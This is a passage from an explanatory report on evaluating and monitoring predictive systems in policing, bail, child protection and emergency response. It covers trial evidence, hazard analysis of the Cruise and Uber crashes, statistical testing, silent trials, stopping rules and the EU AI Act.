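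The results were much better among the men whom outreach workers had referred. Their arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79%, and they were victims of these crimes 43% less often. Most of this improvement was among the men whom the algorithm also rated as high-risk. The researchers had planned to examine this group before they saw the results, which makes the finding more credible than the early success in Shreveport. The outreach workers may have known who was ready to accept help, which police records do not show.

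The wider evidence also favours programmes that offer help. R Street, a limited-government think tank, cites a review of two dozen evaluations of "focused deterrence", in which police and community groups warn people at high risk of violence and offer them social services. Most of these programmes clearly reduced violence. This supports the warnings and services more than the use of an algorithm, since police can often identify such people without one.

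### Staff who already had a view

In the New York bail simulation described earlier, the algorithm made every decision, but in real courts judges see a score and then decide for themselves.

Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examines more than a million criminal cases from before and after the requirement. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and new crimes before trial also increased. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for differing regional trends. The whole state changed its law at once, so other events may explain part of the results.

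Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, the pretrial tool discussed earlier, in which a judge received the score in only some cases. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) analysed about 1,900 cases in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. Providing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on whether defendants were arrested again. Weak evidence suggested that providing it led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men rated as risky.

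Unusually, the researchers tried to estimate the harm to people who posed no danger. They divided defendants into those whose new offence a strict decision would prevent, those who would offend whatever the judge decided, and those who would not offend even if the judge was lenient. Strict bail harms people in the last group without preventing any offence. Nobody can observe which group a defendant belongs to, so the estimates depend on assumptions, including that a strict decision never causes a new offence.

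A later analysis of the Dane County data is less favourable to the tool. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, 2025) found that seeing the score did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and that following the score alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge's own. This is a reason not to assume that judges do worse than any score a court might buy, though it does not refute the New York simulation, which used a more complex model in a city with many judges.

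The Copenhagen dispatchers changed little for a different reason. They already recognised 90.5% of cardiac arrests without alerts, so even perfect compliance could not have produced the ten-point gain the researchers had planned the trial around. Recognition rose by 2.6 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of about 1.6 points to a gain of about 6.8. The software could still be useful in a city where dispatchers miss more arrests.

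Before running a trial, an agency could estimate how many outcomes a prediction might change:

most cases that could improve = real dangers × share that staff now miss × share of those that the system catches

Suppose staff miss 100 of 1,000 real dangers a year, and the system catches 70 of those 100. At most 70 cases could improve. If staff act on half of those alerts and their action works half the time, about 18 cases would improve. Testing the system's accuracy on all 1,000 cases would not show how few would improve.

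### Where predictions did help

The most encouraging randomised trial was in child protection. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Tools on Child Protection* (2022), Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills studied teams that decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The teams could see an algorithm's risk score for randomly chosen reports. Grimon and Mills reported that access to the scores reduced hospitalisations for child injuries by 32% and also reduced the disproportionate attention that the agency paid to Black children.

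The researchers used hospital records to measure harm, so the agency could not improve the result by recording fewer cases of maltreatment. They could also check whether families were investigated more, which is one kind of harm from over-reaction. Notes of the teams' discussions suggested that having the score let workers concentrate on details of the allegation that it left out, so the benefit apparently did not come from simply obeying it. This fits the evidence from Allegheny County, where staff could often tell when a score was wrong because they had other information. However, serious injuries are uncommon, and one agency's result needs to be repeated elsewhere before others rely on it.

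Hospital data also helped in Cardiff, where emergency departments gave the police and their partners anonymised information about the times and places of assaults. Florence and colleagues reported in 2011 that hospital admissions for violence fell from seven to five per 100,000 people in Cardiff while rising from five to eight in comparison cities, a result included in the National Academies workshop summary. This was not a randomised trial, and sharing the data required no sophisticated algorithm. Many assaults never reach police records, so the police learned from the hospitals where violence they would otherwise have missed was happening. The police and council could then move patrols and cameras to those places.

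R Street makes a similar case for risk terrain modelling, which maps features that tend to attract crime, such as vacant buildings and bus stops. It cites evaluations in several American cities where interventions at the mapped places reduced crime. Such a map can point to a remedy, like boarding up a vacant house, whereas a list of squares only gives officers places to drive past.

### Harm that the outcome does not cover

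Some of the people a prediction system harms never appear in its data. In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares compared response times before and after each Chicago police district received ShotSpotter gunshot sensors, using districts without them as a control. Once officers had gunshot alerts to answer, dispatchers took about a minute longer to send someone to an urgent emergency call, and officers arrived almost two minutes later than before. Officers also became less likely to make an arrest at those calls.

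The districts did not receive ShotSpotter sensors at random, so the comparison is valid only if response times would have followed similar trends without them. But the alerts could plausibly delay responses to other calls, since an officer searching an empty street for shell casings cannot answer them. Measures of ShotSpotter's accuracy would not include a resident's longer wait for help after a burglary.

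Gunshot detection has benefits, but it does not clearly reduce shootings. In Kansas City, Missouri, Piza, Hatten and colleagues found that police collected more ballistic evidence after the sensors arrived, but they found no reduction in shootings. Supporters also argue that alerts bring help to wounded people sooner. Surgeons in Camden, New Jersey, found that patients whose shootings triggered alerts reached hospital faster, but they found no clear difference in deaths. A city would have to weigh these benefits against delays elsewhere, and few evaluations measure both.

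Researchers looking for harm to suspects can usually count only what the police record. In the Los Angeles trial, Brantingham and colleagues found that arrests roughly doubled inside the algorithm's squares but did not rise across the divisions as a whole. The increase was in line with the higher crime in those squares, and the racial mix of arrests did not change significantly. But the department made only about 24,000 arrests a year out of 1.5 million contacts with the public, and arrest counts leave out anyone officers stopped, searched and released. The researchers think a large hidden rise in such stops is unlikely, because a smaller share of stops would have had to end in arrest, but they had no data to check this.

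Rare, severe harms are even harder to detect. Suppose one false alert in 10,000 leads to a serious injury. A trial with 2,000 false alerts would have an 82% chance of recording no such injury, and its organisers might report that the system was safe. If the same system produced a million false alerts a year nationwide, about 100 people would be seriously injured. Researchers would need about 235,000 false alerts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new system doubled the injury rate from one to two in 10,000. None of the trials described here was designed to detect anything so rare.

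Jens Ludwig, whose work on bail makes him one of the best-known advocates of prediction, told the National Academies workshop that a fall in crime should not be the only test of success. He called for frequent surveys of how residents feel about the police, and for an agency like the one that approves medicines to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of predictive tools. Surveys would reveal resentment if it were widespread, but they could miss a few people who had suffered badly.

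The worst harms have come to light outside field trials. In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office used an algorithm to pick out likely future offenders, some of them children, and deputies visited their homes repeatedly, often at night. According to R Street, former deputies said they were ordered to pressure people until they moved away or sued. Four residents sued, and in 2024 the office agreed to pay them $105,000, acknowledged that it had violated residents' constitutional rights and ended the programme permanently.

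## How to assess human consequences before release

Most field trials are too small to reveal rare injuries, and they begin only once people are acting on a system's outputs. A developer therefore has to look for serious harm earlier, starting by working out what people will do in response to each output.

### What each output leads to

For each output, the developer can write down what action it triggers, who is harmed if the output is wrong, and what would happen without the system. The table does this for a hypothetical weapon detector in a school.

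| Output | Action | Who bears a mistake | Without the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | A reviewer checks the image and may send police | Pupils in view, and people elsewhere who need the same officers | Someone sees a gun and calls for help, or nobody notices |
| No alert | Nobody acts | Anyone near a real gun | The same, unless the school has relaxed other precautions |
| Camera fault | Staff may not know that coverage has stopped | Anyone near a real gun | Staff know that nobody is watching |

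The last column is easy to get wrong because an agency without a model would seldom do nothing. Liu and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what it would do instead, which is usually to rank people by simple categories. For housing vouchers, those categories reflect a mixture of aims, such as favouring local people and meeting health needs.

The alternatives should also include a very simple model. In Wisconsin, information about pupils' schools and districts was as useful as individual risk scores for targeting help to prevent dropping out. An agency could also spend the money on more help instead of better targeting. Liu and colleagues cite theoretical work which found that when help is very scarce, adding more of it usually does more good than improving the targeting.

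### Whether to attempt the prediction

The next decision is whether to build the model. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) proposes questions for making this decision. It calls a model valid if the model predicts what its users think it predicts. Its running example is a child-welfare hotline, where staff decide which reports to investigate.

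The most useful question is what staff would want to know if they could see the future. Hotline staff might want to know whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The developer then compares that outcome with the outcomes on record.

- A later report about the same child is on record for every case, but someone can report a family when no harm has occurred. Families of colour and poor families are also more likely to be reported again at the same level of real risk.
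- Removal from home is on record only for cases that staff investigated.

The developer also has to ask whether the decision changes the outcome. If an investigation can lead to help for a family, the model has to predict what would happen without the investigation.

The developer should have evidence that each input is a plausible sign of risk or protection, such as an earlier finding of neglect or regular care from a grandmother. Software that claims to predict criminality from faces fails this test. The developer should also describe how the people in the training data differ from those the system will score. In the hotline example, the law changes midway through the records to require teachers and sports coaches to report suspicions, so later calls include cases that nobody would have reported before.

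Finally, the agency has to state the benefit it expects in terms specific enough to test, such as "call workers lack time to read the family's records, and the score will summarise them", rather than "better decisions".

A weapon detector does fairly well on these questions, because staff can search a bag and learn whether the alert was right. A pretrial score does worse, because courts record arrests and missed hearings rather than whether defendants committed crimes or fled. Coston and colleagues stress that good answers are not enough to justify using a model. They offer the questions as a sketch and had not yet tested them with agencies.

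### Looking for unsafe actions

A valid prediction can still lead to a dangerous action. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a four-step method of hazard analysis, which is a structured search for the ways a system's actions, or failures to act, can injure people. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it on real projects.

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
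2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what can give each command and what feedback they receive.
3. For each command, or control action, identify when it would be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about.

The losses need not be injuries. *E-LENS* (2025) gives loss of fairness and loss of reputation as examples.

For the third step, the handbook gives four ways a control action can be unsafe. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) lists them, and the examples below apply them to sending police to a school.

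| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | A reviewer cancels an alert about a real gun |
| Someone takes it and it creates a hazard | Armed officers confront a pupil holding a snack |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | A dispatcher sends officers before the review is finished |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Officers keep pupils in handcuffs after learning that the alert was false |

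STPA also covers accidents in which every component works as designed but the combination is unsafe. A test of the detector alone would miss these. After adding a safeguard, the analysts repeat the analysis, because the safeguard can itself cause harm.

### Cruise: a stop that ended too soon

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. The car hit her at about 18.6 mph and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

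Cruise had designed the pullover as a safety measure, to get a car out of moving traffic after a collision. The engineering firm Exponent traced the second movement to two errors. Its analysis is included in an investigation report that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with a California regulator.

- Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg. The software wrongly placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a pullover.
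- The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pullover should end. The edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place.

The collision software already treated everything other than a vehicle as a pedestrian, so better recognition of pedestrians would not have corrected the response. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The car finally stopped because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault.

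Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting her, but that an attentive human driver would have investigated before driving on. Its engineers relied on Cruise's own data and documents, and did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software.

In STPA's terms, pulling over was an action that created a hazard, and the first stop ended too soon. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, explains that accidents often happen when a controller's picture of the situation is wrong. An analyst could have asked when it would be dangerous to move after a collision, though that question is easier to think of now than it was before the crash. One answer is when a person is under the car, which suggests a rule that the car must stay still after hitting a person until someone has checked underneath, whatever the software estimates about the point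 of impact.

### Uber: a delay to limit false alarms

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | First detected the woman, and classified her as a vehicle |
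| 5.2 to 1.5 | 44–45 mph | Switched between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Recognised an emergency, and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Sounded an alert and began to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Disengaged when the human operator took the wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where the woman had been, so it did not work out that she was crossing. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the one-second delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, either the software was supposed to verify the hazard or the operator was to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down until about a second before the crash.

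After the delay, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would have hit the woman at about 18 mph if it had braked at its maximum permitted strength as soon as it recognised the emergency, or at about 35 mph if it had also obeyed Uber's limit on how sharply braking could increase. The failure to predict her path mattered more, because 5.6 seconds was ample time to stop.

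The delay reduced false alarms but relied on a person to catch real dangers, and Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. According to CollisionWeek, investigators listed inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep the record of an object's movements and to brake as hard as permitted even when a collision was unavoidable.

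A hazard analysis has to cover both false alarms and the measures against them. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives a machine-learning example in which a filter meant to catch wrong answers suppresses correct ones. It also notes that System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) takes a lot of expert labour and that its users are mainly in industries such as aviation. A small agency could start by analysing the one or two actions that can kill someone.

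### Measuring errors in realistic conditions

STPA identifies ways that people could get hurt but does not estimate how often they will. To estimate the frequency, the developer needs test cases like those the system will handle. The best source is a silent trial, in which the system runs on live cases but nobody acts on its outputs.

A good average can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose a detector finds 204 of 220 test guns, or 93%.

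| Condition | Guns found | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors, in good light | 190 of 200 | 95% | 91% to 97% |
| Outdoors, after dark | 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |

A school that wants the detector for its car park should look only at the second row, and it needs more tests before buying because that row's interval is wide. The developer should report results this way for each place, group of people and condition likely to affect the errors.

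A test with no failures at all is also easy to over-read. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

upper bound ≈ 3/n

A system that detects guns in 60 tests without a miss could still have a true miss rate as high as 5%. To show that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 uses, a developer would need about 30,000 trials without one. To make a separate claim for each combination of four kinds of lighting, three distances and two sites, the developer would need to test 60 guns in each of the 24 combinations, or 1,440 tests in total.

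The trials also have to be independent. If a developer tests a system on 3,000 images from ten videos, the results may provide little more evidence than ten trials would, because results for images from the same video tend to be similar.

A clean record also covers only the situations that have occurred. According to Cruise, the San Francisco crash was the first in more than five million miles to injure a pedestrian. Just before the crash, the upper bound on the rate of such injuries was about 0.6 per million miles, but those miles had not tested what the car would do after hitting a pedestrian.

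The choice of test cases can also distort comparisons between groups. Coston and colleagues cite an analysis of New York police stops in which a model's error rates were equal across groups among people the police had stopped, but differed significantly among all the city's residents. A developer who tested the model only on police records would have missed this difference.

### Comparing settings by net benefit

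Net benefit puts correct alarms and false alarms on one scale:

net benefit = (correct alarms − w × false alarms) / N

N is the number of cases and w is the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss, the same ratio that determines the threshold. If one miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, w is 1/50.

In a hypothetical city with 1,000 real emergencies a year, setting A of the system catches 800 and raises 2,000 false alarms. Setting B catches 900 and raises 9,000 false alarms. The city's staff, working without the system, catch 750 and raise 300 false alarms. All three handle the same cases, so the table shows counts without dividing them by N.

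| | A miss is as bad as 50 false alarms | 70 false alarms | 100 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 744 | 746 | 747 |
| Setting A | 760 | 771 | 780 |
| Setting B | 720 | 771 | 810 |
| Setting A, false alarms doubled | 720 | 743 | 760 |
| Setting B, false alarms doubled | 540 | 643 | 720 |

B catches 100 more emergencies than A but raises 7,000 more false alarms, or 70 for each extra emergency. A and B are therefore equally good if a miss is as bad as 70 false alarms. A is better if a miss is only as bad as 50, and B is better if it is as bad as 100.

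The last two rows test whether the choice would still hold under worse conditions than the developer expects. With twice as many false alarms, A and B would tie only if a miss were as bad as 140 false alarms, so A is better than B in every column. But A does worse than the staff alone in the first two columns. A city that valued a miss at 50 false alarms would have good reason to install A on the original figures, but good reason not to if the false alarms might double.

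The result depends heavily on the ratio, so the people who choose it should include some who would bear the false alarms. Like a threshold, the ratio must also reflect how much harm the response can prevent. Net benefit adds everyone's gains and losses together, so it can favour a setting whose false alarms all fall on one neighbourhood. The developer should also calculate net benefit separately for each group.

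### Handing uncertain cases to people

A system can also abstain in doubtful cases and pass them to a person. Whether this helps depends on how well people handle those cases, which are usually the hardest.

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases. It gets 99% of the 9,000 it classes as clear right and 70% of the other 1,000, so it makes 390 errors. If it passes the 1,000 doubtful cases to reviewers who get 80% of them right, the total falls to 290. If the reviewers are tired and get only 60% right, it rises to 490. The developer has to test the reviewers on doubtful cases, because their average accuracy on ordinary cases would not show which total to expect.

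A test of human review should use the real workload and time limit. If 1,000 cases arrive in a day and each takes two minutes, reviewers need more than 33 hours of work to clear them. The operator in Uber's self-driving test car got an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act.

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for deciding when a system should abstain. A common version works as follows.

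1. The developer sets aside n cases with known answers that played no part in training.
2. Each case gets a score equal to one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate a, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and takes the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − a), rounded up, as a cutoff. With 999 cases and an error rate of 10%, this is the 900th score.
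4. For a new case, the system scores every possible answer in the same way and keeps those at or below the cutoff.

A weapon detector might keep "weapon", "no weapon", both or neither as possible answers. If it keeps exactly one, the system uses that answer. Otherwise, a person decides. The method guarantees that the answers kept include the correct one with probability at least 1 − a, however poor the model is.

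The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical pattern. New cameras, a different school or pupils who learn to hide guns from the cameras would violate this requirement. So would the system's own outputs, if they changed which cases came next.

Even when the guarantee holds, it is only an average over all cases. In the bag-screening example, a system that always answered "no weapon" would meet a 95% guarantee and miss every weapon. The developer can fix this by calculating a separate cutoff from cases with weapons. That takes at least 19 such cases for a 95% guarantee and 99 for a 99% guarantee. With fewer, the system must always keep "weapon" as a possible answer.

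A system's errors can be concentrated in the cases that nobody reviews. Suppose a system is guaranteed to include the correct answer in its output 90% of the time, and it returns both possible answers in 800 of 1,000 cases. Those 800 outputs must include the correct answer, so all 100 permitted errors could fall among the 200 cases where the system gives a single answer. Half of those single answers would then be wrong. Developers should measure the error rate for single answers separately.

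### Tuning harder on purpose

All these tests describe the system as it is now, but after release, managers will probably push it harder to raise its target measure. A developer can try this in advance by tuning a series of versions for that measure, each harder than the last, for example by searching through more options or training for longer. The developer can then track how an outcome that nobody has used for tuning changes across the versions.

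The figures below are invented. They describe software that decides where ambulances wait, which its developer tunes in a simulator to reduce the average response time. The last column shows an outcome the developer did not tune for, measured on 2,000 simulated calls from critically ill patients.

| Plans searched | Average response time | Critical patients reached within 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|
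| 1 (current plan) | 10.0 minutes | 70% |
| 100 | 9.2 minutes | 74% |
| 10,000 | 8.6 minutes | 73% |
| 1,000,000 | 8.1 minutes | 64% |

The two measures improve together at first. The difference between 74% and 73% could be chance, but the fall to 64% could not. The developer might find that the last plan keeps most ambulances in the city centre, where they reach many minor calls quickly, and leaves the suburbs uncovered. It would be safer to use a plan from early in the search and add a minimum level of suburban cover to the objective. The test should apply much more optimisation pressure than anyone expects to use, because the outcome can suddenly get much worse.

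The untouched outcome should come from a different source than the target. Coston and colleagues cite a study that checked the Allegheny child-welfare score against hospital records and found that children with high scores were also more likely to need hospital treatment for injuries. But the study compared the score with one further outcome at one level of tuning, so it does not show what more tuning would have done. Liu and colleagues recommend checking whether an evaluation reaches the same conclusion with several different outcomes. A simulator is also limited, because real callers, crews and managers may change their behaviour once the software is in use.

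### When not to release, and what waiting costs

Many checklists ask whether a team has completed every step required before release. Coston and colleagues object that this wording assumes the release will happen and encourages people to brush concerns aside. They would ask instead whether a model is appropriate for the setting at all. Any of these findings would be a good reason to answer no:

- Nobody can say what action will follow an output, or the people who are meant to act have no time to do so.
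- The recorded outcome differs most from the real danger among the people who would bear the mistakes.
- The hazard analysis finds a likely route to death or serious injury that no safeguard blocks.
- The present arrangement has a higher net benefit at the ratio that the agency considers right, or would have if false alarms doubled.
- The tests are too small to rule out a rate of serious harm that the agency has said it would not accept.

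Refusing to release a system may also leave people to suffer harm that it would have prevented. Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025) model this mathematically in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*. In their model, an agency has a limited number of places in a programme that prevents a bad event, such as eviction. In each period, the agency learns more about everyone's risk, but some people suffer the event before it acts.

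The people at highest risk tend to suffer the event first, and they are also the easiest to identify. Those who remain are more alike and so harder to rank. The agency's estimate for each person improves with time, yet its ranking of the remaining people can get worse. Apart from a correction that shrinks over time, the ranking can improve in the next period only if

Var(p) / (1 − mean of p)² < C / t,

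where p is a person's risk per period, t is the number of periods so far and C is a constant. The right-hand side shrinks as time passes, so waiting is harder to justify when risks are high or very unequal.

A hypothetical example shows how much harm waiting for better predictions can do. Of 1,000 tenants, 100 have a 30% chance of eviction each month and 900 have a 5% chance. The city can give 100 of them rent support that always prevents eviction over a ten-month period. If the city acts at once, using a poor score that finds only half of the high-risk tenants, the other 50 places go to low-risk tenants and the support prevents about 69 evictions. If it waits four months for a perfect score, only 24 of the high-risk tenants are still in their homes, so the other 76 places go to low-risk tenants and the support prevents about 41 evictions.

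This argument assumes that a mistake only wastes a place, because in Shirali and colleagues' model the programme never harms the person who receives it. That assumption is reasonable for rent support but not for jail or a visit from armed police, where each mistake harms someone who was in no danger. A city could therefore have good reason to offer rent support based on an early, unreliable score and still refuse to let police act on one that is no more reliable.

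## How to monitor a system in use and what the law requires

An agency that decides to release a system can limit the harm from problems its tests missed. It can start with a silent trial, then let staff act on the outputs in a few places while similar places carry on without the system, and extend it only if the results are good.

### What each stage can detect

Silent trials are best known from hospitals. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025), which describes an international project on testing medical AI, says a silent trial can show how well a system performs locally, which thresholds suit it and whether it fits into staff's work. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* notes that this phase has received less attention than model building or formal clinical evaluation. Skipping it is risky because a tool that works in one hospital may not work in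 another, as a researcher warns in the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

Nobody acts on the predictions in a silent trial, so they can't change the outcomes, and the agency can compare the predictions with what happens under its present practice. But the agency needs a rule for what to do if the system flags what looks like a real gun. Someone outside the response team could watch the alerts, intervene only if the danger is imminent, and mark those cases for separate analysis.

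In the limited trial, the agency should randomly choose the sites where staff act on the outputs. If it plans to equip every school eventually, it can randomise the order and use the schools still waiting as the comparison group.

| Stage | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | False alarms, misses, late alerts, badly chosen thresholds | How staff and the public respond, and injuries from the response |
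| Limited trial | Whether staff act, effects on common outcomes, delays to other work | Rare injuries and slow changes |
| Wider use | Rare injuries, changes over time, people adapting to the system | What would have happened without it, unless some places still lack it |

A rough formula gives the size of a limited trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two rates that average p, using the usual 5% standard of significance,

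cases per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d².

If help arrives dangerously late for 2% of urgent calls, a trial needs about 3,900 calls in each group to detect a rise to 3%. Detecting a rise from 0.2% to 0.3% takes about 40,000 calls in each group. A trial that assigns whole districts instead of single calls needs more calls, because those in the same district tend to resemble each other.

Serious injuries are rarer still. Suppose one in 2,000 police responses to a false alert seriously injures someone. An agency would need about 6,000 such responses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one injury. A city with 20 a week would take almost six years to reach that number. Fifty such cities would take six weeks if they pooled their records. By then, three people would have been injured on average.

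Counting warning signs is quicker than counting injuries. If officers point a gun at someone in one of every 50 responses to false alerts, the city has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case within 150 responses, or about eight weeks. A case like this shows that a false alert could lead to an injury, but not how often that happens.

### What to record about each alert

To learn from its alerts, an agency has to be able to follow each one from the software to the person affected.

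| Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Score, threshold and software version | Checking calibration and comparing versions |
| Reviewer's decision | Measuring how often reviewers are right |
| Action taken, and by whom | Separating an ignored alert from one that led to a stop |
| What people found | Measuring precision |
| Injury, complaint or appeal | Measuring harm |

Each entry needs a time. At Kenwood High School, for example, the times revealed that police set out after reviewers had cancelled the alert.

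A default entry can hide errors. In the Los Angeles plate-reader data, the software recorded "no action taken" if an officer didn't select an outcome. Suppose 1,000 alerts lead to 500 stops, 400 of them justified and 100 of innocent drivers. Officers log 95% of the justified stops, because an arrest needs paperwork anyway, but only 40% of the mistaken ones. The records then contain 380 justified stops and 40 mistaken ones, an error rate of 9.5%, when the true rate is 20%. The other 60 mistaken stops are among the alerts marked "no action taken".

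The default should instead be "not recorded", and the software should keep displaying a reminder until someone fills in the entry. A supervisor could also compare a random sample of "no action" entries with dispatch logs and body-camera footage.

### Auditing the cases that nobody flagged

Records of alerts don't include the dangers the system missed, so the agency has to estimate their number by checking a random sample of the cases the system did not flag.

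Suppose a system screens 100,000 cases a year and flags 1,000, of which 200 are real dangers. Auditors check 2,000 of the 99,000 unflagged cases and find two real dangers. That suggests the system missed about 99 dangers, for a sensitivity of 200/299, or 67%. Because this estimate rests on only two cases, the 95% interval is wide, from about 12 misses to about 360, and the sensitivity could be anywhere from 36% to 94%.

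Auditors can narrow the interval by checking more of the cases that scored just below the threshold, where misses are most likely. They then have to weight the cases, so that one with a 10% chance of being selected counts as ten and one with a 1% chance counts as a hundred. They should still check some of the lowest-scoring cases, because a model's worst misses are the ones it gave very low scores.

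An audit can burden people. Matching emergency calls to hospital records disturbs nobody, but random searches disturb pupils, so a school might instead test its scanner by having staff carry dummy weapons. Courts can't audit predictions about detained defendants in this way.

### Drift, incidents and appeals

Regular checks can catch a system that gets worse with time. For each site and group, an agency can compare the mix of inputs, the number of alerts, precision and calibration with their values at release. If a network normally raises 200 independent alerts a month, chance alone will typically move that number by about 14, the square root of 200, so a month with 250 needs explaining. False alarms can rise while real detections fall, so a steady number of alerts doesn't prove that the system is working well.

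Drift checks can't find a fault that was there from the start. Dutch probation officers used a risk tool called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate whether people would reoffend. The country's justice inspectorate, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, found that the software contained swapped formulas, so it had never predicted the risk accurately. The inspectorate calculates in *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026) that the tool misjudged the risk in about a quarter of recommendations. Someone could have found the fault by working out a few dozen scores by hand from the published formula and comparing them with the software's.

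Staff should also report incidents in which nobody was hurt, such as police setting out on a cancelled alert. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor, told the National Academies workshop about a "handoff problem", in which officers may use an output in ways that neither the agency nor the developer expected. For instance, an officer might keep returning to an area because past forecasts often named it. The agency might learn of this from an incident report, but not from error rates.

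Appeals protect people and are another source of information about errors. They work only if people know that a system played a part in what happened to them. Even then, the number of successful appeals is a poor estimate of the number of mistakes, because many people lack the time or legal help to appeal.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

Before releasing a system, an agency can set a rule for how much trouble would be enough to stop using it. If the agency waits until trouble occurs to decide, it will probably find reasons to continue, especially if the measure it reports is improving.

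Suppose an agency will accept wrongful armed responses to 1% of alerts. It could decide to suspend the system if it counts 18 such responses within 1,000 alerts. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of a needless suspension is about 1.4%. The chance of suspension rises to about 70% if the true rate is 2%, and to about 99% if it is 3%. The count can only go up, so staff can check it every day without making a needless suspension more likely.

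Some events, such as a death caused by a response to a false alert, should stop the system the first time they happen. The rule should also name who can suspend the system, and this should not be someone whose performance is judged by the system's metrics. Staff need to keep practising the procedure they would return to if the system were suspended. After any major update, the system should go back to a silent trial, because the earlier results came from different software.

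### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others that it classes as high-risk. Article 5(1)(d) bans systems that use only profiling (automated evaluation of personal data) or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The law firm Wiggin gives the example of a police force that predicts criminal behaviour using only age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.

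The word "solely" makes the ban narrow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a system can use profiling if it supports a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Any extra information must be real, substantial and meaningful, so a police force can't escape the ban by adding a token fact. The ban also doesn't cover forecasts about places, predictions of administrative offences or systems used purely for national security. It has applied since February 2025 and been enforceable since August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum reported about a year after it took effect that no authority had announced enforcement action.

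According to the forum's analysis, a system outside the ban will count as high-risk instead. That is right for most scores that help police assess individuals. The Act's list of high-risk uses also covers sorting emergency calls, but it does not mention maps of likely crime or cameras that detect guns, so these may fall outside both the ban and the high-risk duties. It is also unclear whether the Act covers older statistical tools. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) examines whether OxRec, for example, counts as AI.

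For high-risk systems, the Act gives developers several duties.

- Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and test the system against measures and probability thresholds chosen beforehand.
- Reach an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions.
- Design the system so that people can oversee it, understand its limits, resist automation bias and stop it.
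- Monitor performance after sale and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, or ten if someone has died.

Under the EU AI Act, agencies that use the system must assign trained people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they think it poses a serious risk. Most public bodies must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who could be affected, how those people could be harmed, and what the agency will do if they are, including how they can complain. The Act does not require them to estimate how many people the system will harm.

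None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but a law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The National Law Review reported that the amending law came into force in July 2026. Duties for listed uses such as policing now start on 2 December 2027, and duties for AI in products already covered by EU safety law start on 2 August 2028.

### The United States

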